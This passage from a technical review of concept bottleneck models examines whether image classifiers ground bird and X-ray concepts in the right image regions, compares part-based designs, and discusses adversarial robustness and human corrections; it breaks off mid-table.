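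Here $u_n$ is the centre of the patch, $v_n$ is the annotated position of the part, $D$ is a reference length and $a$ is the tolerance. The paper's main text gives $D$ as the diagonal of the box around the bird, but its formula uses 224 pixels, the width of the image. With the formula, a tolerance of 0.15 is about 34 pixels. The test covered only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, on body parts that were visible. These are the results at this tolerance:

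| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A randomly placed patch would be within 34 pixels of a given point about 7% of the time. With class-level labels, the model's patches for tail and leg concepts were therefore less accurate than random ones. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the head is the most useful part for telling species apart, and under class-level labels anything that identifies the species also predicts its tail colour. The head's high value of 0.80 is not strong evidence of grounding, because a model that uses the head for everything will also use it for head concepts.

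The network was the same in both columns, so most of the difference must come from the labels. Instance-level labels moved the evidence for body and wing concepts towards the correct part but hardly helped with legs. The overall hit rate rose only from 0.42 to 0.48 because accuracy on the head fell.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The score was how often the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other one, so guessing would give 50%. The model scored 51.9% with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, so even with the better labels it could barely tell where on the bird a shared attribute was.

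Instance-level labels helped on the SUB benchmark, which gives generated birds one attribute that their species doesn't have. Bader and colleagues found that an independent CBM trained on these labels reported the new attribute in 32.8% of pictures and the missing original attribute in 26.4%. With class-level labels, it reported the new attribute more often, in 40.8% of pictures, but it reported the missing one in 48.4%. Better labels alone didn't solve the problem, because the joint CBM still reported the missing attribute more often than the new one, at 32.9% against 27.1%.

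### How much the annotations can explain

If concept scores contained only what the annotators marked, CBMs would predict the species much less accurately than they do. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the species from the true instance-level marks for the 112 concepts, without the image. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. Chance is 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but the joint CBM in the same audit reached 72.6% with class-level labels and 58.2% with instance-level labels.

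They left class-level labels out of this experiment because those would have let a classifier look up the species. They also treat the 37.5% as a reference point instead of a limit, because the marks contain errors and reduce each attribute to yes or no. A model given the exact shade of a belly may legitimately identify more species than one given only the mark "yellow belly". The gap shows that the models use information beyond the marks, but not how much of it comes from the wrong part of the image.

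### Four design choices

To find the source of this information, Saralajew and colleagues identified four design choices that can let class information into the concept scores:

- With a large receptive field, a concept score can draw on the whole bird and its background.
- When all concepts use the same features, evidence for one concept can also raise the scores of others.
- A concept score usually grows with the length of the feature vector as well as with its direction, so one long vector can raise many scores at once.
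- In joint training, the class loss changes the concept predictor and can turn a concept score into a signal for particular species.

The third point follows from the formula for an ordinary concept logit. With features $h(x)$ and concept weights $w_i$,

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h(x) = \|w_i\|\,\|h(x)\|\cos\theta_i.$$

Only the angle $\theta_i$ between the two vectors measures how well the features match the concept. The models in the main experiment therefore used the cosine alone. For each concept, they compared a learned vector $p_i$ with the features $h_i(u,v)$ in every cell of the image grid and kept the best match:

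$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\,\cos\big(h_i(u,v),\,p_i\big).$$

After training a model on class-level labels, the researchers froze its concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores alone. The classifier's accuracy measures how much class information the scores contain. The researchers varied the receptive field by replacing a ResNet50, whose features can draw on most of the image, with BagNets, whose features each depend on one square patch. The number in a BagNet's name is the width of the patch in pixels.

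| Network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
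| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Species accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, then 32%, then 16% as the receptive field shrank. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50's concept scores comes from outside a local patch.

However, the drop in concept accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of the decline. Under class-level labels, a species' list of concepts effectively identifies the species, so a model that predicts the concepts less accurately also loses class information. The smallest patches are often too small to show a shape or pattern. BagNet-9's concept accuracy of 76% is even lower than the 79% that Bader and colleagues measured for networks that marked almost every concept as absent.

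Joint training provides clearer evidence because it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% while cutting concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The class loss evidently made the concept scores more useful for identifying species but less accurate as descriptions of the bird, even in a network with small patches and separate features for each concept.

Sharing features reduced the class information in the scores, contrary to what was suspected, and also made the concepts less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the cosine scores. A single vector can't point in the direction of two different concepts at once, so it can't fully match both the colour and the pattern of the same wing. Sharing might have a different effect with ordinary scores.

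Only a separate experiment on a standard CBM tested the length of the feature vector. Removing the influence of both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%. This suggests that the lengths contained class information. But even before this change, the model was much worse than a normal CBM, and its concept accuracy was not far above what marking every concept absent would achieve, so the result may be weak evidence about well-trained models.

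Saralajew and colleagues trained only seven of the 16 possible combinations of four networks, two ways of arranging features and two kinds of training. They did not train the ResNet50 jointly, for example, and joint training might have a larger or smaller effect in a network with a large receptive field. BagNets and ResNets may also differ in more than the receptive field. The researchers therefore don't claim to have measured exactly how much each cause contributes.

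They consider the 43% for the BagNet-33 trained on concepts alone to be close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. But the 43% comes from class-level labels, while the 37.5% comes from instance-level marks, and the same design reached only 25% with instance-level labels. A value near 37.5% also doesn't show that the scores are grounded, because the model with 43% used the head for wing and tail concepts.

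Raman and colleagues had concluded that a network's depth matters more than its receptive field. This result is compatible with the audit's finding because the two concern different things. Their leakage test used specially computed patterns and shapes that gave no clue about one another. The audit measured how much species information the scores contained on ordinary photographs, where the rest of the bird gives many clues.

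### When the labels give no shortcut

If the training data cause most of the problem, an ordinary CBM should learn to use the right region when trained on better data. Furby and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their playing-card pictures, without changing the model's design or the training method. The concepts were the three cards in each picture, and the class was the poker hand. They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 pictures.

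The first version contained cards drawn at random from all 52. The second contained hands chosen so that each class was equally common, which made some cards appear together more often. The saliency maps were about equally good in both versions, with most of the relevance on the correct card. A moderate correlation between concepts therefore did no visible harm. This matches the experiments on 3D shapes, where accuracy dropped only at high correlations.

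The third version used class-level labels. Each of the six hands always had the same three cards, and only 11 different cards were used. Most of the maps no longer pointed to the right card, although the models still predicted over 99.9% of the concepts correctly. Every card in the labels was visible in the picture, so label errors can't explain the failure. This makes it better evidence than CUB that concepts appearing together are enough to cause poor grounding.

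The individual cards mostly fit this explanation. The two, three and four of hearts made up the straight flush, and neither the two nor the four appeared in any other hand, so the model had no reason to tell them apart. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two different hands, and their maps were correct. But the five of diamonds appeared in three hands, more than any other card, and the model still seemed to predict it from the five of clubs when both cards were present. With only six possible hands, one distinctive card can identify the hand and therefore the other two cards. Showing a concept in more combinations doesn't help much if the model can still recognise each combination.

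Furby and colleagues conclude that CBMs need accurate concept labels and many different combinations of concepts. Their experiments with playing cards show that the standard design can learn grounded concepts under these conditions. But cards are an easy case because they lie apart from one another and carry clear symbols, while the parts of a bird are small, adjacent and sometimes hidden.

They also trained CBMs on over 200,000 chest X-rays with instance-level labels. The maps for different findings in the same X-ray differed, as they should if each concept has its own evidence. When they made class-level versions using only the most common combination of three, four or five findings, the maps for all the findings became nearly identical.

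However, the instance-level maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than the class-level maps for some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, but worse for others, such as lung opacity. The labels may partly explain this, since software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. Also, a class-level model that uses the same area of the lungs for every finding can match the outlines for some of them by chance.

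## Can a model be built to predict each concept from the right region?

Researchers have built models that locate concepts much more accurately than standard CBMs, mostly with little or no loss of class accuracy. But these designs control which feature-map cells a concept score uses, and in a deep network a single cell can contain information from most of the image. Only networks that process small patches separately limit which pixels can affect a cell, and they classify less accurately.

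*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) takes the most direct approach, assigning each concept to a body part in advance. Five other designs tie concepts to image regions in different ways and need different annotations. The last column of the table gives class accuracy on CUB, first for the design and then for a comparison model from the same paper. The papers use different networks and image crops, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

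| Design | What ties a concept to a place | Location labels needed | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-prototype CBM (Huang and colleagues) | Learned patterns for parts | A list of which concepts share a body part | 78.6%; standard CBM 77.2% |
| Locality-aware CBM (Hwang) | CLIP's matches between patches and phrases | None | 75.2%; label-free CBM 73.2% |
| Concept locator (Wan and colleagues) | The concept's own strongest response | None | 76.1%; ordinary classifier 76.7% |
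| *SL-CBM* | A map computed for each concept | None | 60.9%; post-hoc CBM 58.9% |
| CHILI (Kazmierczak and colleagues) | Parts of CLIP that match concept outlines | Outlines of concepts | 64.90%; CLIP-based CBM 65.05% |
| Part-factorised CBM (Ramachandram) | A fixed list of concepts for each part | Part positions in some images | 88.9%; same model without part positions 86.4% |

### Prototypes for body parts

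A standard CBM averages its feature map over all positions before it predicts any concept. Huang and colleagues suspected that this makes it easy to learn a concept from the wrong place, so they removed the averaging. Their model learns 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors meant to represent parts of the object. It compares each prototype $p_j$ with the feature vector $z_u$ in every cell $u$ and keeps the best match:

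$$a_j(x) = \max_u\, \mathrm{sim}(z_u, p_j).$$

A linear layer then predicts the concepts from these 2,000 values. The map for each concept is the average of the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept.

Three additional losses are meant to keep the maps in the right place:

- Cross-layer alignment compares the last feature map with an early one, which is closer to the pixels. It computes the similarity between every pair of cells in each map and penalises differences between the two sets of similarities. If the head and wing look different in the early map, they should also differ in the last one.
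- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the picture and requires the feature map to flip or rotate with it. For a change $T$ and feature extractor $h$, the loss is $\|h(T(x)) - T(h(x))\|_2^2$.
- Prediction alignment computes the centre of each concept's map. It pulls the centres together for concepts about the same body part and pushes them apart for concepts about different parts.

The table shows how the trustworthiness score changed as the researchers added one loss after another. The score measures how often a box around the map's peak contains the annotated part. Swin-S is a transformer.

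| Version | Score, ResNet18 | Score, Swin-S | Class accuracy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 22.6 | 11.7 | 77.2% |
| Prototypes only | 44.6 | 30.2 | 77.2% |
| With cross-layer alignment | 51.2 | 35.3 | 77.8% |
| With prediction alignment added | 57.6 | 38.9 | 77.9% |
| With cross-image alignment added | 62.8 | 42.4 | 78.6% |

The prototypes accounted for the first 22 points of improvement on ResNet18, more than half the total. Some of that gain may reflect a better map method, because the standard CBM's maps came from Grad-CAM++ while the new model supplied its own. The later gains of 18 points don't have this problem, so they are more certain.

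The maps also leave out 1,990 of the 2,000 prototypes, any of which can affect the concept score. Cross-image alignment doesn't make the cells local either. Suppose each cell contains its own local features plus an average over the whole image. Flipping the image moves the local features but doesn't change the average, so the loss is zero even though every cell depends on every pixel.

Huang and colleagues therefore also blacked out the body part that each concept names. Concept accuracy fell more when the model was trained with the three losses than without them, which suggests that the losses made it depend more on the named parts. The test would have been stronger if they had also blacked out unrelated parts.

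Training needs no part positions, but it does need the list of concepts for each body part.

### Letting CLIP choose the patches

The locality-aware CBM needs neither concept labels nor part lists. Hwang and colleagues gave each concept one prototype and used CLIP to estimate where the concept might be. They divided each photograph into patches, used CLIP to measure the similarity between every patch and every concept phrase, and kept the most similar phrases for each patch (seven on CUB). They then trained the prototypes of these candidate concepts to predict the class together, which led the prototypes to represent useful local features.

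Another loss connects the prototypes to the concept scores. Let $V_k$ be the contributions of all cells to the score of concept $k$, and $M_k$ the similarities between those cells and the concept's prototype, restricted to the three strongest candidates per cell. A softmax turns both into shares that add up to 1 over the image. Training then reduces

$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V_k \,\|\, M_k),$$

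where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of shares are equal. If the prototype for "black beak" matches the cell at the beak, the score for "black beak" should come mostly from that cell.

The researchers compared Grad-CAM maps with points and boxes they drew themselves. Each table entry gives the label-free CBM's result, then the locality-aware model's, in percent.

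| Pictures | Map contains the annotated point | Share of the box covered | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65.3 → 72.4 | 37.6 → 51.2 | 28.3 → 29.7 |
| ImageNet animals | 56.9 → 82.4 | 40.8 → 70.1 | 26.3 → 28.6 |
| Cars | 38.3 → 71.6 | 26.8 → 53.2 | 18.2 → 30.4 |
| Skin diseases | 86.6 → 84.6 | 46.0 → 49.9 | 35.3 → 36.9 |

Some of this improvement comes from larger maps. Overlap rises only slightly if a map covers more of the box but also more of the area outside it. On the animal pictures, the averages imply that the highlighted area more than doubled, and a larger area is more likely to contain the right point. The results for cars are more convincing because overlap also rose substantially.

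Grad-CAM also favours the new model. The model's concept predictor averages the feature map and applies a linear layer, so Grad-CAM shows almost exactly the contributions that $L_{\text{local}}$ trains. The deletion test provides more independent evidence, and this model's scores dropped the most in it, but the test had no control region.

The researchers acknowledge that CLIP can still introduce errors through the choice of candidates. Reducing the patch width from 56 to 32 pixels lowered the share of the box covered on CUB from 51% to 44%, probably because CLIP can't recognise a body part from such a small piece.

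### Shrinking the area around a peak

The concept locator of Wan and colleagues is a distinct approach because the model chooses each location itself. In every training step, the method finds the cell $u^*$ where a concept has its highest value and places a Gaussian mask there:

$$m_u = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-u^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It multiplies the concept's values by this mask before averaging them, and an extra loss penalises the difference between the masked and unmasked values. The mask's width $\sigma$ starts large and shrinks during training. At $\sigma = 1$, a neighbouring cell keeps 61% of its value and a cell three steps away keeps about 1%.

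The mask makes a concept's evidence compact, but if the map for a beak concept peaks on the tail, the mask doesn't move that peak to the beak. Wan and colleagues warn that the locator can settle on the wrong features when classes are similar or the data contain spurious correlations. The much lower keypoint error they measured on CUB suggests that many peaks were near the right part, although smaller map values also reduce that error.

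Twenty people also rated the explanations, and their average satisfaction rose from 0.153 to 0.317. This doesn't show that the maps were right, since people may prefer a small, tidy spot. The model lost more accuracy on ImageNet than on CUB, scoring 73.6% on ImageNet compared with 76.4% for an ordinary classifier.

### Maps inside the model

*SL-CBM* computes a map for each concept as part of the prediction. One set of weights per concept turns the features in every cell into a value, and together these values form the map $S_c$. The class map is a weighted sum of the concept maps,

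$$S_y = \sum_c w_{y,c}\, S_c,$$

where $w_{y,c}$ is the weight of concept $c$ for class $y$ in the label predictor. If "wings" has a large weight for "plane", the class map for "plane" resembles the map for "wings". Training needs concept labels but no regions, and a penalty on the entropy of the maps makes them more compact.

On RIVAL-10, where people outlined the attributes, the model predicted 99.1% of classes and 90.2% of concepts correctly, compared with 98.7% and 85.7% for CSS, an earlier CLIP-based CBM. Its maps were not clearly better than those from CSS. Their overlap with the concept outlines was 16.2%, against 17.1% for CSS, but 44.6% of the highlighted area lay on the concept, against 39.3%. The new maps were therefore more precise but covered less of the concept.

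The class maps probably overlap the objects by about 14%, not the 0.14% that the paper lists. All the class-level values are about a hundredth of what one would expect, which suggests that these columns contain fractions rather than percentages.

The model computes its concept scores with a cross-attention module that combines the maps with a summary of the whole image, so information can affect a concept's score without appearing in that concept's map. The class map doesn't show the summary's contribution either.

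CHILI, the method of Kazmierczak and colleagues, works on CLIP without retraining it. It splits the contribution of each patch $i$ to CLIP's similarity score further, by layer $l$ and by attention head $h$, a small unit that collects information from the patches in its own way:

$$S = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{l,h,i} + \varepsilon.$$

The small remainder $\varepsilon$ comes from other parts of the encoder. The method first smooths each head's map with a median filter, because transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few unrelated patches. It then gives each head a weight based on how well its map overlaps with outlines of the concepts in a set of annotated images:

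$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big].$$

IoU is the overlap, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight grows with it. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, an overlap of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.55 and an overlap of 0.1 gives 0.18. The method multiplies the smoothed maps by these weights and adds up the results to get the new concept score. It discards the rest as context.

The maps improved a little. Their overlap with concepts on ImageNet rose from 46.2% to 47.7%, and with whole objects from 57.1% to 60.2%. The AUC for detecting concepts in bird photographs rose from 0.485 to 0.533, still close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Class accuracy fell by 0.15 points on CUB and 0.75 points on ImageNet.

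Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that accuracy barely changed on CUB because CLIP relied mostly on the objects there. A simpler explanation is that the correction didn't change the scores much. Each head has one weight for all images and positions, so the new score still adds up evidence from the entire image. The annotation also takes a lot of work, since they used the outline of one concept for every training image.

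### Assigning concepts to body parts

Ramachandram's part-factorised CBM fixes in advance which part of the bird each concept is predicted from. It starts from DINOv3, an image transformer that stays unchanged during training and divides each photograph into 32 by 32 patches. A list assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to 12 body parts. The model predicts the other 19, which describe overall size and shape, from the whole bird.

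The model first estimates for each patch $n$ how likely it is to be on the bird. This number between 0 and 1 is the foreground gate $g_n$. Each part $p$ then has a learned query vector $q_p$, which the model compares with a vector $k_n$ from every patch:

$$s_{p,n} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt d} + \log(g_n + 10^{-6}) - \frac{\|r_n - \mu_p\|^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors and $r_n$ is the position of the patch. The last term is a Gaussian prior that favours patches near the expected position $\mu_p$. At the start of training, $\mu_p$ is the part's average location in the annotated photographs and $\sigma_p$ is five patches, but training can change both. A softmax over the patches turns the values $s_{p,n}$ into attention weights $a_{p,n}$. If two patches are otherwise equal, one with a gate of 0.01 gets a ninetieth of the weight of one with a gate of 0.9.

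Each part's token is a weighted average of the patch features, and each concept score uses only the token of its own part. The score for "black wing" therefore can't use the beak token, however the model is trained.

The names on the list don't ensure that the wing query finds the wing. For this, the model computes the average position of its attention, or centroid, and a loss penalises its distance from the annotated part:

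$$m_p = \sum_n a_{p,n}\, r_n.$$

Ramachandram varied how many training images came with part positions. Pointing accuracy is how often the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the annotated position. A randomly chosen patch would meet this criterion about 1% of the time.

| Images with part positions | Pointing accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 (0.5%) | 52.8% | 88.5% |
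| 54 (1%) | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 (10%) | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (100%) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Annotating positions in only 27 images gave three quarters of the pointing accuracy of full annotation, even though those images can cover at most 27 of the 200 species. Among these designs, this was by far the most accuracy for the amount of annotation. DINOv3 probably represents the same body part similarly across species, so a few examples are enough to identify it.

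The small number covers only the location annotations. All training images also had instance-level labels for the 312 attributes. Ramachandram expects the method to work best on single objects in familiar poses, such as birds or cars in catalogue pictures.

According to the abstract, class accuracy stays within a point of a fully supervised version even without any part positions, but the results show a gap of about 2.5 points. With 27 annotated images, the gap is only half a point, so a few part positions appear to help classification slightly.

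The paper attributes the grounding to the centroid loss, because the Gaussian prior reached only 8.0% without it. But the prior also seems to help when combined with the loss, since a similar model without the prior reached 59.2% instead of 70.4%. Using automatically discovered clusters of features instead of human part positions worked much less well, reaching at most 21.4%, and some of the clusters fell on branches or fences.

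A model can attend to the right region and still predict the wrong concept. For a photograph of a Lazuli bunting, the model attended to the right areas of plumage and gave six blue attributes a score of about 1.00 each, but all six were wrong according to CUB's labels. This may be a problem with the colour labels. In other examples, according to the paper, the fault lies in the concept predictor itself.

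Joint training could also put species information into a concept score even when that score is computed from the right part. In a version trained sequentially, the concept scores contained less species information and were much better calibrated, but class accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.1% and pointing accuracy from 70.8% to 64.2%.

### When pixels outside the map matter

The model predicts "black wing" from the wing token alone, but this does not restrict the prediction to wing pixels. DINOv3 is a transformer, so its patches exchange information before the part queries use them, and the wing token may also contain information about the head.

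In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in four bird classifiers that use unnamed prototypes. The best known is ProtoPNet, which also inspired the model of Huang and colleagues. For each test image, they found the prototype that matched most strongly and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They then used projected gradient descent to weaken the match by changing only pixels outside the box.

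If the map showed everything that mattered, these changes would have no effect. One measure is how far the box $b$ moves between the original image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$, and the other is how much the best match $a$ weakens:

$$1 - \frac{|b(x)\cap b(\tilde x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\tilde x)|}, \qquad \frac{a(x)-a(\tilde x)}{a(x)}.$$

The researchers also tried to repair the models. During training, they passed each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two maps. They combined this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. Each entry gives the results before and after the best repair.

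| Model | Change in box | Weakening of match | Class accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same or rose by up to one point. The second pass made training about 40% slower, while masking augmentation added almost no training time and produced much of the improvement. With masking alone, ProtoPNet's match weakened by 5.0% instead of 23.7%. The best version of TesNet didn't use the second pass.

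ProtoPNet's match weakened by only 7.0% when the researchers built it on VGG16 instead of ResNet34. They attribute this to VGG16's smaller receptive field, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The attack had a budget of 0.4, which is 102 of 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With changes that large allowed, the results show that pixels outside the box can matter, but not that invisible noise is enough. They also don't show whether the box is in the right place, because a model that always used the tail to detect a beak could get a perfect result if nothing outside the tail mattered.

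### Networks that see only small patches

The local model of Saralajew and colleagues uses a BagNet, so by construction no pixel outside a cell's patch can affect that cell.

The concept score is the best match over all patches, so changes outside the best patch can raise the score but can't lower it. If the best patch for "hooked beak" gives a match of 0.8, a change elsewhere could create a match of 0.9, but the score can't fall below 0.8. An attacker who can't change the best patch can therefore add a false concept but can't erase a true one.

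Using small patches for this protection greatly lowered species accuracy in the audit, and the network can still choose the wrong patch. Part positions like Ramachandram's might correct that choice, but none of these papers combined them with small patches.

### Few tests under attack

None of the papers on the six concept designs includes an adversarial attack among its main experiments. The closest evidence comes from networks with unnamed prototypes. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) attacked ProtoPNet with noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. They chose a prototype of a bird's head that the network had correctly matched to the head in a test image. The noise reduced the prototype's similarity to the head and increased its similarity to another part of the image. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype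 to the bird's belly but still predicted the correct species.

In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they tested the network on uncompressed pictures of these species, the matches became much weaker, although people could barely see a difference. The maps had not shown that the compression mattered. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the network more robust but less accurate.

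Other attacks on prototype networks don't depend on small noise. In *Birds Look like Cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated the prototypes and planted backdoors. They also discuss how CBMs can defend against these attacks, but such a defence wouldn't necessarily protect a concept score from altered pixels.

The part-factorised CBM may be harder to mislead in this way because its Gaussian prior favours the usual position of each part. But the prior makes distant patches less likely without ruling them out. If $\sigma_p$ stays at five patches, a patch ten steps from the expected position loses 2 points in $s_{p,n}$, which cuts its weight to about 14% of its original value. An attacker could offset this by raising the match between the query and that patch by slightly more than 2. The attacker might not need to move the attention, because noise could also change the features inside the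 correct patch.

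## What do brittle and ungrounded concepts do to explanations, corrections and class predictions?

Brittle and ungrounded concepts harm explanations most clearly, because a model can predict the right class while giving the wrong reasons. Some evidence, mostly indirect, suggests that they also make human corrections less useful. Very little is known about their effect on class predictions when nobody is attacking the model.

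### The right class for the wrong reasons

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a knee X-ray for which an attacker raises the score for bone spurs on the thigh bone to a very high value while the arthritis grade stays the same. They warn that the false score could prompt expensive medicines or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

In their experiments, the attacks changed X-ray concepts without changing the grade. The rest of the scenario is hypothetical, since no doctors took part. A doctor would normally look at the X-ray as well as the score.

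A model can also predict the right class for the wrong reasons without any attacker. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared CBMs that learn from human concept labels with CBMs that get their concepts from large pretrained models. All the CBMs used the same 112 CUB concepts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is best.

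| Model | Source of concepts | Species F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| VLG-CBM | Object detector | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| CBM with generated labels | LLaVA, a vision-language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| LaBo | CLIP similarities used directly | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The label-free CBM recognised species almost as well as the standard one, although its concepts were far worse. As AUC is normally defined, a value of 0.25 would mean that the model usually ranks images without a concept above images with it. That is unlikely across 112 concepts, so the order of the models is more reliable than their AUC values.

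LaBo had equally poor concepts but was much worse at recognising species. Debole and colleagues attribute this to its underlying network, the only one here not already trained on CUB. Prior training on CUB would also explain the label-free CBM's success. If the network's features already separate the species, 112 numbers computed from them can preserve much of that information, whatever concepts the numbers are named after.

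### How much of the class the scores explain

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of a model's species accuracy its visible concept scores can account for. As in their tests of design choices, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the frozen scores. The bypass gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = \text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of the probe on its scores}.$$

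They fitted another probe to scores rounded to "present" or "absent", and a third to the CEM's internal vectors. These are the species accuracies:

| Training labels | Model | Model itself | Scores | Rounded scores | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Class-level | Joint CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
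| Instance-level | Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The CEM's bypass gap is 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with instance-level labels. In both cases, the probe on the vectors comes close to the model's own accuracy, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors, which a person reading the scores never sees. This is partly by design, because the vectors are meant to carry class information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) found that CEMs also leak information between concepts.

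The joint CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so it cannot bypass them, yet the model still has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap comes from training the label predictor together with the rest of the model, whereas the probe is trained afterwards. A similar effect could account for about half of the CEM's 7.2-point gap. With instance-level labels, the joint CBM's gap is only 1.0 point, so the CEM's 15.3-point gap is much stronger evidence of a bypass.

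With instance-level labels, rounding the CEM's scores also lowers the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%. Much of the species information is therefore in small differences between scores, such as 0.62 and 0.71, that a person would read as the same answer.

The probe measures what information the scores contain, but not whether the model uses it. A CEM might rely almost entirely on its vectors even though its scores would support 69.7% accuracy. Blurring parts of the bird gives some evidence of this. Blurring the part that a concept names changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases but barely moved the concept's score on average. Someone comparing that score before and after would not learn why the prediction changed.

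However, the average covers only the concept whose part was blurred, and some of the other 111 scores may have changed more. The published results also don't include how often the predicted species changed when an unrelated part was blurred. The test shows that a score can fail to reflect a change that affects the model's prediction, but not that every changed prediction resulted from changes in the vectors.

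### When a true correction misleads

An intervention should help because a person can see something that the model got wrong. Saralajew and colleagues explain how an ungrounded score can prevent it from helping. The label predictor learns how to use the "curved beak" score from the values it receives in training. If those values reflect the species, it learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. When a person inspects the beak and changes the score to describe its shape, the label predictor still treats the new score as evidence of the species.

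Suppose a model computes "curved beak" from the tail. The score $s$ is usually 0.9 for species A and 0.1 for species B, and the lead of A over B is

$$m = 5s - 2.5.$$

A photograph shows an unusual bird of species B with a visibly curved beak. The model gives the curved beak a score of 0.1, so A's lead over B is −2 and the model correctly predicts B. A person sees the curved beak and changes the score to 1. The lead rises to 2.5 and the model now predicts A, so a true correction has made the prediction wrong.

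Independent training avoids part of this problem, because the label predictor learns from annotated concepts instead of the model's scores. But if class-level labels mark a curved beak as always absent in species B, the label predictor still learns to treat a curved beak as evidence against B.

The usual intervention test on CUB can't detect this kind of failure. Researchers simulate the person by replacing predicted scores with the dataset's labels. The class-level label for the bird in the example is "no curved beak", so the simulated person would never make the correction that caused the error. Replacing all 112 scores with class-level labels gives the label predictor the species' standard list of concepts, including ones that aren't visible in the photograph, so the test measures how well the label predictor recognises that list.

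Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions themselves, and Sinha and Zhang call the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

### Do better-located concepts respond better to corrections?

*SL-CBM* offers the most direct comparison between models with different concept maps. Its researchers replaced the values of up to 110 CUB concepts with the correct ones, choosing the concepts at random or by rankings such as the model's uncertainty. Only their own model, which they trained to locate each concept, made fewer errors after the corrections. A post-hoc CBM and CSS, the earlier CLIP-based model, got worse. The researchers conclude that corrections can do harm when a model hasn't learned its concepts faithfully.

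Besides better location, higher concept accuracy could also explain this difference. SL-CBM predicted 83.7% of the concepts correctly, compared with 69.4% for the post-hoc CBM and 59.2% for CSS. The scale of the scores may also matter, since a post-hoc CBM's scores needn't lie between 0 and 1. If its scores for "striped" usually range from −0.1 to 0.2, replacing one with 1 gives the label predictor a value far outside the range it was trained on. Converting the corrections to each model's usual range would separate this effect from poor grounding.

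### What wrong labels do to corrections

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a related problem by training CBMs on concept labels after flipping each label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. The last column shows species accuracy after they replaced every predicted concept with its correct value.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | All concepts corrected |
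|---|---|---|---|
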